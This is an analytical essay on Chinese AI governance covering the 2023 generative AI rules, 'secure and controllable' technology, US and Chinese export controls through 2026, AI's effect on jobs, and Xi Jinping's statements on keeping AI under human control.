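It is easier to see how officials apply the formula when they publish both a draft and a final version of their rules, as they did for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released the draft on April 11, 2023 and invited comments. In July it issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, with six other bodies, including the NDRC and the ministries responsible for science and industry.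 The rules took effect on August 15.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public | The same, with an explicit exemption for firms and institutes that do not serve the public |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
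| Training data | Providers guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Prohibited output | Providers retrain the model within three months to stop a recurrence | Providers correct the model and report to the authorities, with no set deadline |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | For services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
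| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in cases that other laws do not cover | None of its own; existing laws apply |
| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values and not incite subversion of state power | The same |

Only some of this softening is evidence that regulators favored development. The April draft required output to be true, which no company could have guaranteed because a language model writes by predicting likely text. Read strictly, that clause would have shut down every chatbot in China, so changing it corrected a drafting mistake. Dropping the fines and narrowing the security assessment were real concessions, since companies could have operated under the original terms.

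In the July text, the regulators added the principle that the state gives equal weight to development and security and combines the promotion of innovation with governance by law. They added it while making the rules lighter, about six weeks after the commission that Xi heads had asked for better security governance of AI. The same principle could also have justified keeping the fines.

The July text kept the political requirements almost unchanged. It still bans content that incites subversion or undermines national unity, and a service's influence on opinion triggers the remaining assessment, which is why "security assessment" is a better translation than "safety assessment". This matches the priorities Xi gave the Politburo in 2020, which put political security first and left everything else open to adjustment. The rules may also be lighter because some of the bodies that joined in July,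 whose job is to promote industry, bargained for it. But bargaining does not explain why the political clauses barely changed, unless all the parties knew those clauses were not negotiable.

### A constraint or a licence

Analysts disagree about whether the formula restrains growth at all. *Understanding Xi Jinping's 'reform and opening up'*, published by the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, holds that Xi places ideology, politics and national security before the economy. This reflects Charles Parton's view that Party control explains most of what Xi does. The paper notes that the Central Committee's reform decision of July 2024 was the first such document to give national security its own heading. Zichen Wang similarly concluded from the 2020 speech that officials can no longer override some risks in the name of development.

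The 2022 study manual supports them. It told officials, whose careers had long depended on economic growth in the places they ran, that "Development and the improvement of material living standards are not everything."

The same manual provides part of the case for the other reading. The Center for Strategic Translation's editors noticed that many of its passages justify old development policies as ways to prevent danger, presenting lower inequality as protection against political polarisation and cleaner air as a way to avoid discontent. The editors could not tell whether these were the real reasons or a way to push a reluctant bureaucracy into reforms that the leaders wanted anyway. The Council on Geostrategy thinks contradictions between the Party's goals bother it less than they bother Western critics, as long as the goals together help keep it in power. In the 2024 decision, the Central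 Committee listed development and security, along with efficiency and fairness, among the "major relationships" that officials must handle properly, but left them to decide how.

Judged by what officials will sacrifice for it, the formula is a real constraint in some areas but not others. To protect political security, Chinese chatbot makers have to filter and test their products and give up some features, and the 2023 revision did not lift that burden. Officials relaxed the requirements on accuracy and other safety faults within three months. The white paper tells officials to define security boundaries and hold to a bottom line, but for AI it draws that line clearly only around the Party's rule.

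The leaders also accept slower or costlier growth to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The manual calls foreign "strangleholds" on Chinese supply chains the Achilles' heel of the economy. The Center for Strategic Translation's editors summarize the resulting rule as holding that GDP growth cannot justify dependency.

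## "Secure and controllable" technology and the drive for self-reliance

Chinese officials worried about dependence on foreign computers long before Xi announced his security doctrine. They feared that even if a machine worked perfectly, its maker, or the government its maker answers to, could spy through it, switch it off or refuse to repair it. They came to call the technology they wanted instead "secure and controllable" (安全可控). When they turned to AI, they kept the word "controllable" but applied it to a quite different danger as well.

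### From computer rooms to AI

In February 1994 the State Council introduced classified protection (等级保护), under which operators guard each computer system according to its grade. In 2007 the Ministry of Public Security and three other agencies set out the detailed scheme, with five levels based on the harm a breach could do, from damage to the interests of a person or company up to exceptionally grave damage to national security. From level three upwards, operators had to choose security products that came from Chinese-owned makers and whose core technology was Chinese intellectual property. This rule applied only to security products such as firewalls, so a bank could still keep its accounts on American mainframes and databases.

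In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for America's National Security Agency, gave journalists documents on the agency's worldwide surveillance. He told a Hong Kong newspaper that the agency had hacked targets on the Chinese mainland, including Tsinghua University. In March 2014 newspapers reported from his documents that the agency had also broken into the servers of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Chinese commentators had long suspected American suppliers, and Snowden gave them evidence. A less dramatic risk of relying on those suppliers became clear in April 2014, when Microsoft stopped routine security updates for Windows XP, which many Chinese offices still used.

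Xi took charge of a new Party group on cybersecurity in February 2014 and told its first meeting that there was no national security without cybersecurity. In May the state internet office announced security reviews of products for important systems. Its spokesman said the reviews would check whether products were secure and controllable, to prevent suppliers from using their position to take over or interrupt customers' systems or collect customers' data. The reviews tested what a supplier could do, and a foreign company could in principle pass them.

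The banking regulator made the test much harder for foreign suppliers. In September 2014 it and three ministries told banks to increase their use of secure and controllable technology by at least 15% a year from 2015, to reach at least 75% of the total in 2019. Guidelines issued that December required suppliers of some products to file their source code with the regulator and to hold Chinese intellectual property. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other American business associations asked Xi's cybersecurity group to postpone the policy, arguing that it would cut China off from the world market and weaken its security. Members of the American cabinet also protested, and the regulator suspended the rules in April 2015.

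The National Security Law of July 2015 calls for "self-reliant and controllable" (自主可控) strategic technology in one article and "secure and controllable" core network technology, infrastructure and data in the next. Legislators softened the wording in the Cybersecurity Law of November 2016, which promotes "secure and trustworthy" (安全可信) products, but they also made classified protection a duty of every network operator and required security reviews of sensitive purchases for critical infrastructure. Officials at the internet regulator said "trustworthy" meant that customers should keep control of their data and equipment and remain free to change supplier.

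Xi was more explicit about where technology came from. In April 2016 he told a symposium of officials and internet executives that a company whose key components came from abroad was like a house built on someone else's foundations. But he also asked officials to work out which technologies China could import, provided they were secure and controllable, and which it had to develop itself.

The State Council applied the word "controllable" to AI in its 2017 national plan, which called for "safe, reliable and controllable" development (安全、可靠、可控). Until then officials had mostly worried about what suppliers might do with the technology they sold, but with AI they also had to consider how the system itself might behave.

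### Three meanings of "controllable"

| What "controllable" means | Example | Who or what might take control | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not dependent on foreign suppliers | Xi in April 2025: an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software | A foreign company or government | Chinese chips and software |
| Governable by the state | The commerce ministry in October 2026: "ensure that AI technology is safe and controllable" (确保人工智能技术安全可控) | Exporters, foreign buyers, criminals | Licences, registration and bans |
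| Directed by the people who use it | A committee under the science ministry in 2021: people may "suspend the operation of AI systems at any time" | The AI system itself | Tests, monitoring and a way to stop it |

The 2021 example comes from a set of ethical norms, under the heading "ensure controllability and trustworthiness", and it makes clear who should have control. Many other uses are vaguer, and translating them all as "controllable" hides the difference. A Chinese model running on Huawei chips may not depend on foreign technology but still fail to follow instructions, while an American model may reliably follow the instructions of a user in Shanghai until the company that runs it cuts off the account.

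Xi used two of these meanings at the Politburo's April 2025 study session. Xinhua put self-reliance in the headline of its readout, and Xi called on China to "face disparities head-on" and concentrate on mastering high-end chips and foundational software, the basic programs AI developers build on. He wanted these to form a system that was *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), the National Security Law's phrase for technology that China controls itself.

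Three paragraphs later he asked officials to ensure the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI. The sentence first lists laws, ethical criteria, monitoring of the technology, early warning and emergency response, which suit a system that may misbehave or be misused. Nothing in the passage concerns suppliers. It comes close to calling for control by human users, but the state would run most of these arrangements, and Xi did not mention a user's power to stop a machine. He was explicit about human control only in later speeches.

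### American chip controls and Beijing's response

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the limits in 2023 and 2024. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. China's leadership saw the controls as confirming Xi's warning about building on other people's foundations.

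US export controls also made Chinese officials wary of the chips China could still buy. In July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weakened chip designed for China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did. Officials had applied the same test to foreign suppliers in May 2014, but this time they also had a domestic chip industry to protect.

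Chinese laboratories have kept up better than many supporters of the controls expected. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Chinese start-ups made significant progress in closing the gap with American leaders in the summer of 2026. This does not prove the controls failed, because Chinese companies could get around them by renting time on American chips in other countries, and might be further ahead with unrestricted access.

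In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced AI chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had previously advised that its rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company or its foreign subsidiaries more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed that accounts for the precision of its calculations. Linked data centres count together towards the limit,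 and a centre that already has the chips needs permission before it starts renting out more than that amount to such companies.

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit on remote access at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the American government's term for AI.) DeepSeek reported training a leading model in 2024 with 2,048 older Nvidia chips, which by published speed amount to well over twice the limit. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips abroad to run services or modest experiments, but not to train a model of that class in the same way. BIS also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users.

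The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Xi met Trump in Shenzhen the same day. Two days earlier, China's commerce ministry had accused Washington of stretching national security and abusing export controls, and threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* in Global Times, a newspaper the Party controls. Global Times' account of the Shenzhen meeting (2026) attributes the complaint about chips to a Chinese scholar. The remarks it reports from Xi are about trade in general terms and keeping AI under human control.

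Chinese diplomats were thus demanding access to chips that Xi wants China to be able to do without. The two aims are compatible if self-reliance will take years and Chinese laboratories need computing power now. American officials have begun to reason much like the Chinese regulators of 2014. Global Times (2026), reporting from an internet conference in Wuzhen, describes an order for US federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, on grounds including supply chains and data security.

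### Beijing's own export list

On October 16, 2026, a month before the American rule, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. In *技术出口目录修订* (2026), Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a law firm founded in Beijing, counts six proposed bans and 17 restrictions among the AI technologies. The proposed bans include tools that generate and disguise malicious code, AI agents for sensitive government and defence systems, and models trained on "core data", the state's most protected category of data.

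The drafters proposed controlling the core technology of large models that meet any one of several criteria. These include training that used at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a size of two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and a place among the world's leaders. The Biden administration used the same calculation threshold in 2023 to decide which American developers had to report to Washington. Model weights, source code and training methods would count as core technology. The Straits Times names Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as examples of models at the two-trillion mark. It says the size test applies to models trained on "important data", while the law firm treats data and size as separate grounds for control.

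The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that the AI list was meant to keep the technology safe and controllable and to encourage open-source development. The spokesperson said malicious-code tools could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, and could harm national security and "humanity's common security" (人类共同安全) if "non-state actors or malicious entities" got hold of them. China would therefore manage such technologies to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and it wanted to work with other countries against the risks of proliferation and loss of control (失控).

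This goes further than the AI Plus programme, in which the State Council mentioned neither malicious outsiders nor loss of control. A trade regulator has now used both dangers to justify rules that Chinese companies must follow. The spokesperson also switched between two meanings of "controllable". An export licence lets the state decide who receives a model, but it doesn't make the model obey the recipient.

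The argument about criminals and terrorists also applies to only part of the list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) notes that the draft covers designs for stacked AI chips and three-dimensional flash memory, which are of little use to anyone without access to a chip factory. The Chinese experts the newspaper interviewed spoke of stopping the outflow of core technology and preventing foreigners from "cherry-picking" it.

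Foreign observers suspect a bargaining motive. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules*, which covers the solar, biotechnology and machinery controls from the same week, infers that regulators have been told to find new sources of leverage because other countries are trying to end their dependence on China for rare earths. Beijing has used the catalogue this way before, adding algorithms to it in 2020 after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business. The ministry may well want to prevent misuse, as it said of malicious code, while using the rest of the list to protect industry and gain leverage.

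The exemptions are harder to reconcile with the misuse argument. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would fall outside the controls, and companies that want to publish a new model's weights would get a licence automatically. Anyone, including the non-state actors the ministry warned about, can download such a model and retrain it. The proposed ban would still stop sales of purpose-built attack tools, but for general models the ministry chose to protect the open-source strategy that has helped Chinese laboratories win users abroad.

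Part of the package is already binding. Since October 16, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) has required exporters of the listed technologies to register beforehand and state the recipient, destination and intended use. Registration is also required when foreigners take over a Chinese owner of such technology. In late November, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope of both the listed technologies and the registrable activities as unsettled.

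The consultation closed on November 15 without a published outcome. The Global Times commentary *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* noted that it had ended and defended the draft. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. The ministry had meanwhile finalized separate controls on some legged robots and their software, which the Singapore newspaper Zaobao reports will take effect on December 29.

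### Does self-reliance crowd out safety?

There is a strong case for self-reliance, partly because Chinese regulators can demand code, training records and access to staff from a domestic developer but not from an American company that serves its model from Virginia. A hospital whose AI runs on foreign chips could also lose repairs and updates during a diplomatic dispute, putting its patients at risk. If dangerous tools do exist, registering their export helps a government know where they have gone.

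The first argument against the drive for self-reliance is that it leaves fewer staff and less computing power for safety work. Engineers who rewrite software for less mature Chinese chips cannot spend that time testing models for dangerous behaviour, and a laboratory short of computing power has to choose between training its next model and examining its current one. This is plausible, but laboratories seldom publish how they divide staff and chips between development and safety testing, so the size of the effect is a guess. American chip controls also cause much of the scarcity, which would remain if Beijing dropped the "secure and controllable" slogan.

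Replacing foreign technology also carries a risk. The 2014 bank rules would have pushed lenders to replace foreign systems they had run for years with domestic ones that had a shorter record, on a schedule of percentage targets set by regulators. Similar quotas for AI chips or models could reduce the country's dependence on foreign suppliers but make its hospitals or power grids less reliable for some years.

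The word "controllable" may do more harm than the budget, because an official instructed to use "controllable" AI can claim to have complied by showing that the chips, the software and the developer are all Chinese, even if nobody has checked whether the system does what it is told. Xi kept the demands for self-reliance and for control over AI systems separate in April 2025, but the commerce ministry combined them in October 2026. Provincial officials have an obvious reason to focus on self-reliance, since they can verify it from a purchase order.

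Export controls can also restrict safety tools. The draft list would ban exports of certain highly accurate systems for detecting AI-made fakes and require licences for others. The drafters may reasonably fear that forgers would study a detector to evade it, but foreign newspapers and election officials would lose a defence against fakes. Foreign researchers could still test a restricted Chinese model through its online service, since the ministry does not count that as an export. They would need Beijing's permission to study the model's unpublished weights, but the ministry proposes to grant this automatically for joint research that uses overseas resources.

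## Jobs, social stability and ethics

Most people in China are more likely to notice AI taking over their work or a fraudster using it to copy a relative's face than to learn whose chips run their hospital's software. Xi has linked AI to such everyday concerns since September 2018, when he wrote to the first World AI Conference in Shanghai that the technology raised new questions in law, security, employment, ethics and government.

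### Jobs: from a passing mention to a policy

A month after that letter, at the Politburo's first study session on AI, Xi asked officials to study the technology's legal, ethical and social problems. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) treats the session mainly as confirmation that AI still mattered to the Party's plans for development and governance. Officials became more specific after ChatGPT appeared. In summer 2023 Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, suggested that it would bring a "new industrial revolution" with large effects on labour, according to a note by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank.

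Employment was already a sensitive issue. In June 2023 official unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3%, and the statistics bureau then stopped publishing the figure. It resumed in January 2024 but excluded students, which lowered the rate. A property slump and the government's crackdown on private tutoring, which had employed many graduates, explain the 2023 peak better than AI does.

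Xi devoted a Politburo study session to employment on May 27, 2024 (translated in CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes That Promoting High-Quality and Full Employment*). He made young people's jobs the top priority, asked officials to assess how major policies and projects affect employment, and called for an "employment-friendly" pattern of development. The State Council used that phrase two years later in the title of its policy on AI and jobs.

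The State Council had already asked for more AI training and closer assessment of employment risks in its AI Plus opinions of August 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* reports that the Central Committee called for better assessment of how new technology affects employment in October 2025. It adds that Li Qiang's government work report of March 2026 promised measures to promote jobs and entrepreneurship as AI develops. It also notes that existing AI rules dealt with content, data and algorithmic ethics but gave no systematic early warning about jobs.

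Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026) reports that the labour ministry said in January 2026 that it would issue a policy on the subject. At the same briefing, officials said that China had created 12.67 million urban jobs in 2025, with unemployment averaging 5.2%, and had subsidised more than 11 million training places, according to the news site Huanqiu. One of their five new training schemes for 2026 covers AI skills. In a commentary also carried by Huanqiu, Qiu Chaoyi told readers not to see AI as a monster, since earlier machines had ended up creating more work than they destroyed. But he conceded that AI might take over standardised, entry-level jobs. Graduates apply for those jobs, so his reassurance is weakest for the group with the highest unemployment. In September 2026, unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds who were not students was 18%, up 0.3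 points from a year earlier, against 5.2% overall, according to *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

In its employment plan for 2026–2030, the State Council ties jobs to the country's "long-term peace and stability" (长治久安) and makes avoiding mass unemployment its bottom line. It also promises a job for at least one member of every household with nobody in work. Huang notes in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* that the plan prioritises steady employment in labour-intensive industries, where automation could remove the most jobs at once.

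### The measures of October 2026

On October 10, 2026, vice labour minister Li Zhong announced an initiative on AI and employment and spoke of "responsible development of technology", according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). On October 16, the State Council's General Office signed the long-promised policy, a set of opinions with 18 tasks, and published it on October 23.

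Several tasks would expand AI, for example by creating new occupations such as AI trainer and steering data-labelling work to poorer inland regions. The sixth task would slow its adoption in some industries. Officials are to use AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and to be cautious about the "scope, intensity and pace" (范围、力度、节奏) of its use in labour-intensive industries. The General Office encourages companies to explore an "unemployment buffer period" (失业缓冲期), in which they would warn affected workers before a large rollout and help them move to other work.

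Under the seventh task, officials who review AI projects in fields with market-access rules must also assess the risk to jobs if a large shock to employment is likely. In other fields, they are to do so in light of local conditions. The eighteenth task extends the state's existing system for preventing mass unemployment to cover AI, and agencies are to respond jointly to labour disputes that AI causes.

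Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, says Beijing used to let technology advance and leave the labour market to adapt, but now wants to coordinate the two from the start. She also argues that companies take time to adopt what AI can already do, which gives officials a chance to prepare, according to a China Daily report relayed by the Egyptian site elbalad.news.

The General Office's opinions give workers little firm protection. They set no length for the buffer period, no limit on job losses and no penalty, whereas the AI Plus opinions set numerical targets and dates for adoption. 聯合新聞網 opened its report by saying that Beijing "requires" companies to explore a buffer period, but the opinions only "encourage" (鼓励) them to do so. China's Labour Contract Law already gives workers 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay in many dismissals, so a buffer period would help them only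 if it lasted longer or included real retraining.

Existing labour law may do more to protect workers. In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau publicised a case in which a company had automated the collection of map data and dismissed an employee who did it by hand. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice, not an outside change of circumstances. Arbitration rulings in China don't set binding precedent, but employers pay attention to cases that officials publicise.

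The opinions also do not mention household registration, though reforming it might matter more than notice periods. CSIS summarises work by a leading Chinese labour scholar who considers changes to both welfare and household registration necessary. Registration ties many public benefits to a person's home district, so a migrant who loses a factory job in the city often has little support there. The General Office does want more gig workers in pension and injury schemes.

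### Why rumours and fraud count as AI risks

In the spring of 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man who had allegedly used ChatGPT to invent a story about a train crash that killed nine people. Weeks later, police in Baotou said a fraudster had persuaded a businessman to transfer 4.3 million yuan within ten minutes by using AI to imitate his friend's face and voice on a video call.

Any government would want to stop the second man. The Party also treats the first as a serious danger, because it considers guiding public opinion part of governing. A false report of a crash competes with the official account and may turn grief into anger at officials, which Xi's security doctrine counts as a political risk. AI makes it easy to write such stories and illustrate them with fake pictures. A chatbot can also trouble the Party without saying anything false, if it answers a question about Taiwan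 or the 1989 protests as a foreign historian would. Chinese regulators use the same powers, including rules on labelling AI-made content, to protect the public from deception and the Party from criticism. An official can delete an accurate complaint as a "rumour", and the person who posted it has few ways to object.

At a Politburo study session on November 28, 2025, Xi asked officials to "draw our swords" against "online chaos" (网络乱象) and break up the businesses that profit from it, according to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). He wanted platforms, bloggers and the agencies that manage them to spread "positive energy", and the internet to serve as a front line for ideological leadership.

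AI comes up once in the readout. Xi said that AI, big data and other new technologies bring "new challenges" for governing the internet but also provide "supporting conditions". He asked officials to encourage new internet technologies, put research to practical use, and improve security regulation according to the type and level of risk. He did not mention deepfakes, fraud or rumours by name. CSET's translators conclude that he sees AI more as a help to the Party's control over the internet than as a threat to it.

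That reading fits the passage, though one short passage in a readout is weak evidence. It also fits Xi's earlier remarks. The South China Morning Post reported that at the 2018 session he included public security and governance among the uses of AI. AI can detect fake posts as well as write them, and the state has more computing power and better access to platforms' data than most people who spread rumours. But the same advantages help officials find true posts that embarrass them, and Xi did not ask for any safeguard against that.

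### "People-centred" AI and the ethics rules

English texts use "people-centred" for two Chinese phrases. *Yi ren wei ben* (以人为本) means putting human beings first, and Chinese diplomats use it in proposals to other countries. *Yi renmin wei zhongxin* (以人民为中心) means putting "the people" at the centre, as the collective for which the Party claims to speak. The General Office used the second phrase in its opinions on jobs. Both phrases support retraining a worker, but they have different implications when a person's interests conflict with those of the state. A blogger can appeal to the first as an individual, but has to persuade the Party that the second supports the blogger's case.

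"AI for good" (智能向善) became a diplomatic theme with the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023. The initiative calls on developers to respect international law and "humanity's common values", and on governments to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. In Shanghai in 2026, Xi again asked countries to develop AI "for the positive and for good".

Domestic rules developed alongside these slogans. In 2019 an expert committee under the science ministry published eight principles for responsible AI, including fairness, privacy and shared responsibility, and in 2021 it published ethical norms. Neither had legal force. In 2022 the Party and the State Council told institutions doing ethically sensitive research in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up review committees. Trial measures that took effect in December 2023 explain how the committees work. The developer's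 own committee, which must include outsiders, examines a project first. A second panel of experts then reviews the riskiest kinds of project, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where people's safety or health is at risk.

A committee that the developer appoints has an incentive to approve the developer's projects, so the second review matters more. Officials are still testing how to apply such reviews to AI. In July 2026 Ke Jixin, a vice minister of industry, promised a pilot programme for AI ethics review. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports this alongside plans to deepen the use of AI in industry and offer open-source models to the world.

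Xi described the ethical problem more broadly in Shanghai that month, in four questions, none of which mentions jobs. He asked how people are to "get along with thinking machines", how to ensure *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can adapt to the ethical challenges of technology, and how to achieve AI for all while the divide between countries widens. The first question is the strangest, since people do not usually need to get along with a tool. Yet Xi went on to say that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity", rejecting the idea of the machine as a companion or a rival. He did not discuss what would follow if it became either.

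### Should these risks come first?

There is a good practical case for putting fraud and job losses first. Both are already happening, and the victims can complain. Police can count fraud cases and the statistics bureau publishes unemployment every month, so ministers can tell roughly whether a policy is working. A city full of jobless graduates is also a more immediate threat to the Party's rule than a laboratory accident that may never occur.

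The weak point in this case is measurement. In a 2026 review of research on AI and inequality, Li Lixing and Wang Anqi of Peking University find that the effect on workers depends on whether firms adopt the technology, which tasks it replaces and how employers reorganise. They call for better measures of actual adoption and closer study of young people in entry-level jobs. The unemployment rate does not distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by weak demand. The favourable figures are also limited. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) cites a 789% rise in AI job advertisements on one recruitment platform, but this does not show how many other jobs disappeared. The statistics bureau's decision in 2023 to stop publishing youth unemployment shows that a measurable harm can become less visible just when it is politically awkward.

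The objection to this ranking is that visible harms may take attention away from rarer, much worse ones. This seems a minor problem for jobs, because labour officials would not otherwise be testing whether models could help make biological weapons. It is more serious at the internet regulator, which is responsible for political content as well as other dangers from AI models. Its staff hear about a forbidden answer within hours if a user posts a screenshot, but they may not notice that a model can help a poisoner until somebody uses it that way. Monitoring trends and responding to early signs works for unemployment, but there are no monthly figures to watch for an unprecedented disaster.

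Some Chinese texts name both kinds of harm. The most detailed is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published with other bodies and revised in September 2025.

| Text | Everyday and social harms | Rarer, graver dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review measures, 2023 | Algorithms that can mobilise public opinion | Highly autonomous systems where safety or health is at risk |
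| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Disinformation, bias, loss of privacy | Misuse by terrorists; human control |
| Safety framework, revised 2025 | Disruption of employment, dependence on chatbots | Misuse for weapons; AI escaping human control |
| Politburo on the internet, November 2025 | Online "chaos" | None named |
| State Council on jobs, October 2026 | Displacement, biased hiring algorithms | None named |

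The last two had narrow subjects, so it is natural that they don't mention graver dangers. But they came from the bodies with the most power over officials' careers, while the safety framework, which covers those dangers at greatest length, is voluntary guidance.

The same decision can also risk both job losses and accidents with AI that operators cannot stop. The General Office wants companies to put AI into dangerous jobs first, which benefits miners who no longer have to go underground. But it also places AI in mines and chemical plants, where a system that fails to stop when instructed could do far more damage than one that drafts letters. In its opinions on jobs, the General Office asks officials to assess how such projects affect employment, but does not mention testing whether operators can stop the machines.

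## Keeping AI under human control: what Xi says about losing it

Xi has spoken mostly to foreign audiences about whether people can keep control of AI. On October 18, 2023, he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in his keynote at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations wrote to the secretary-general asking him to circulate the text as a General Assembly document (Zhang, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023).

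The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) addresses human control in a paragraph about testing AI systems according to their risk. The government gives the duty to developers, asking "R&D entities" to make AI more explainable and predictable, to ensure that it "always remains under human control", and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. These demands are connected, because an operator can hardly correct a system whose behaviour nobody can anticipate or reconstruct.

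The Chinese text sounds graver than the English in one place. It says AI governance bears on the *mingyun* (命运), or fate, of all humanity, while the English version uses "future". But *mingyun* also appears a few lines later in Xi's standard diplomatic slogan about a community with a shared future for mankind, so the word is weak evidence of alarm.

The initiative has no legal force, and the government did not explain what a developer should do if it cannot ensure control.

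### The Shanghai speech

Xi returned to the subject at greater length on July 17, 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference. In four "observations," he said countries should develop AI openly and use it for growth, keep it safe and controllable, stop it from eroding the world's cultural diversity, and agree on global rules, with the United Nations playing an important role. Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) gives the official Chinese and English texts side by side.

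In the observation on safety, Xi asks governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI. He does not define either kind. In ordinary usage, inherent risks, such as a model behaving unpredictably, come from the technology itself, and secondary risks, such as lost jobs, come from its spread through society. He then calls for laws and regulations, monitoring of the technology, early warning and emergency response, so that countries can prevent abuse and malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control".

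The order of that last list is the best evidence that Xi means more than crime or bad products. The Chinese text distinguishes *lanyong* (滥用), careless or excessive use, from *eyong* (恶用), use with bad intent, and puts human control after both. If Xi had been thinking only of careless users and criminals, he would not have needed to add it. Chinese speeches often pile up overlapping phrases, so this is not proof, but in the same speech Xi also asked how people should get along with machines that think, and said that AI should be a tool. Both remarks concern how AI relates to people in general.

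In 2023 the government asked developers to ensure control of AI, and in Shanghai Xi extended this request to countries, through arrangements that mostly only a state can run. This is more ambitious, since a national emergency response could deal with a system that its developer had failed to contain. It is also vaguer, because it doesn't require any company or agency to do anything in particular. The request sounds firmer in English, where countries "should put in place" these arrangements, than in Chinese, where they should "promote the building of" them (推动构建).

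He later used the image of the horse to describe China's own record. The Chinese word is *qianlima* (千里马), a horse that can run a thousand *li*, about 500 kilometres, in a day. Xi said China improves its laws, policies and ethical rules so that this horse runs both fast and steadily. He did not mention a rider, reins or any reason to slow down. Two days later, Xinhua commentators wrote that Xi had shown how to "steer" (驾驭) the horse well.

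In Chinese, the sentence about the horse begins by saying that China has always given equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The official English version begins by saying that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". An English reader could take this as a promise to put safety first, which the Chinese wording rules out.

### Where he spoke of losing control

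Xinhua's commentary of July 19 quotes Xi as saying that measures against loss of control (失控) must be improved in time. It places this next to the line about the horse without giving a source for either. Both come from the Shanghai speech, but Xi spoke of losing control in its closing passage, after announcing training places and cooperation centres for developing countries. He quoted a classical maxim about adapting to changing times, then said in one sentence what AI's speed requires.

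Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, repeated almost the same sentence on September 15, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Xinhua's English version of his remarks is closer to Xi's Chinese than the official translation of the speech is.

| Xi's Chinese, July 2026 | Literal meaning | Official English, July 2026 | Guo in English, September 2026 |
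|---|---|---|---|
| 越是一日千里 | The more AI advances a thousand *li* a day | "With AI advancing at a staggering speed" | "As AI develops at an incredible speed, it is all the more important" |
| 监管治理的尺度越要精准把握 | the more exactly we must judge the measure of regulation | "make its oversight and governance precise and effective" | "calibrate regulation and governance on AI" |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | the more promptly we must improve measures against loss of control | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" |

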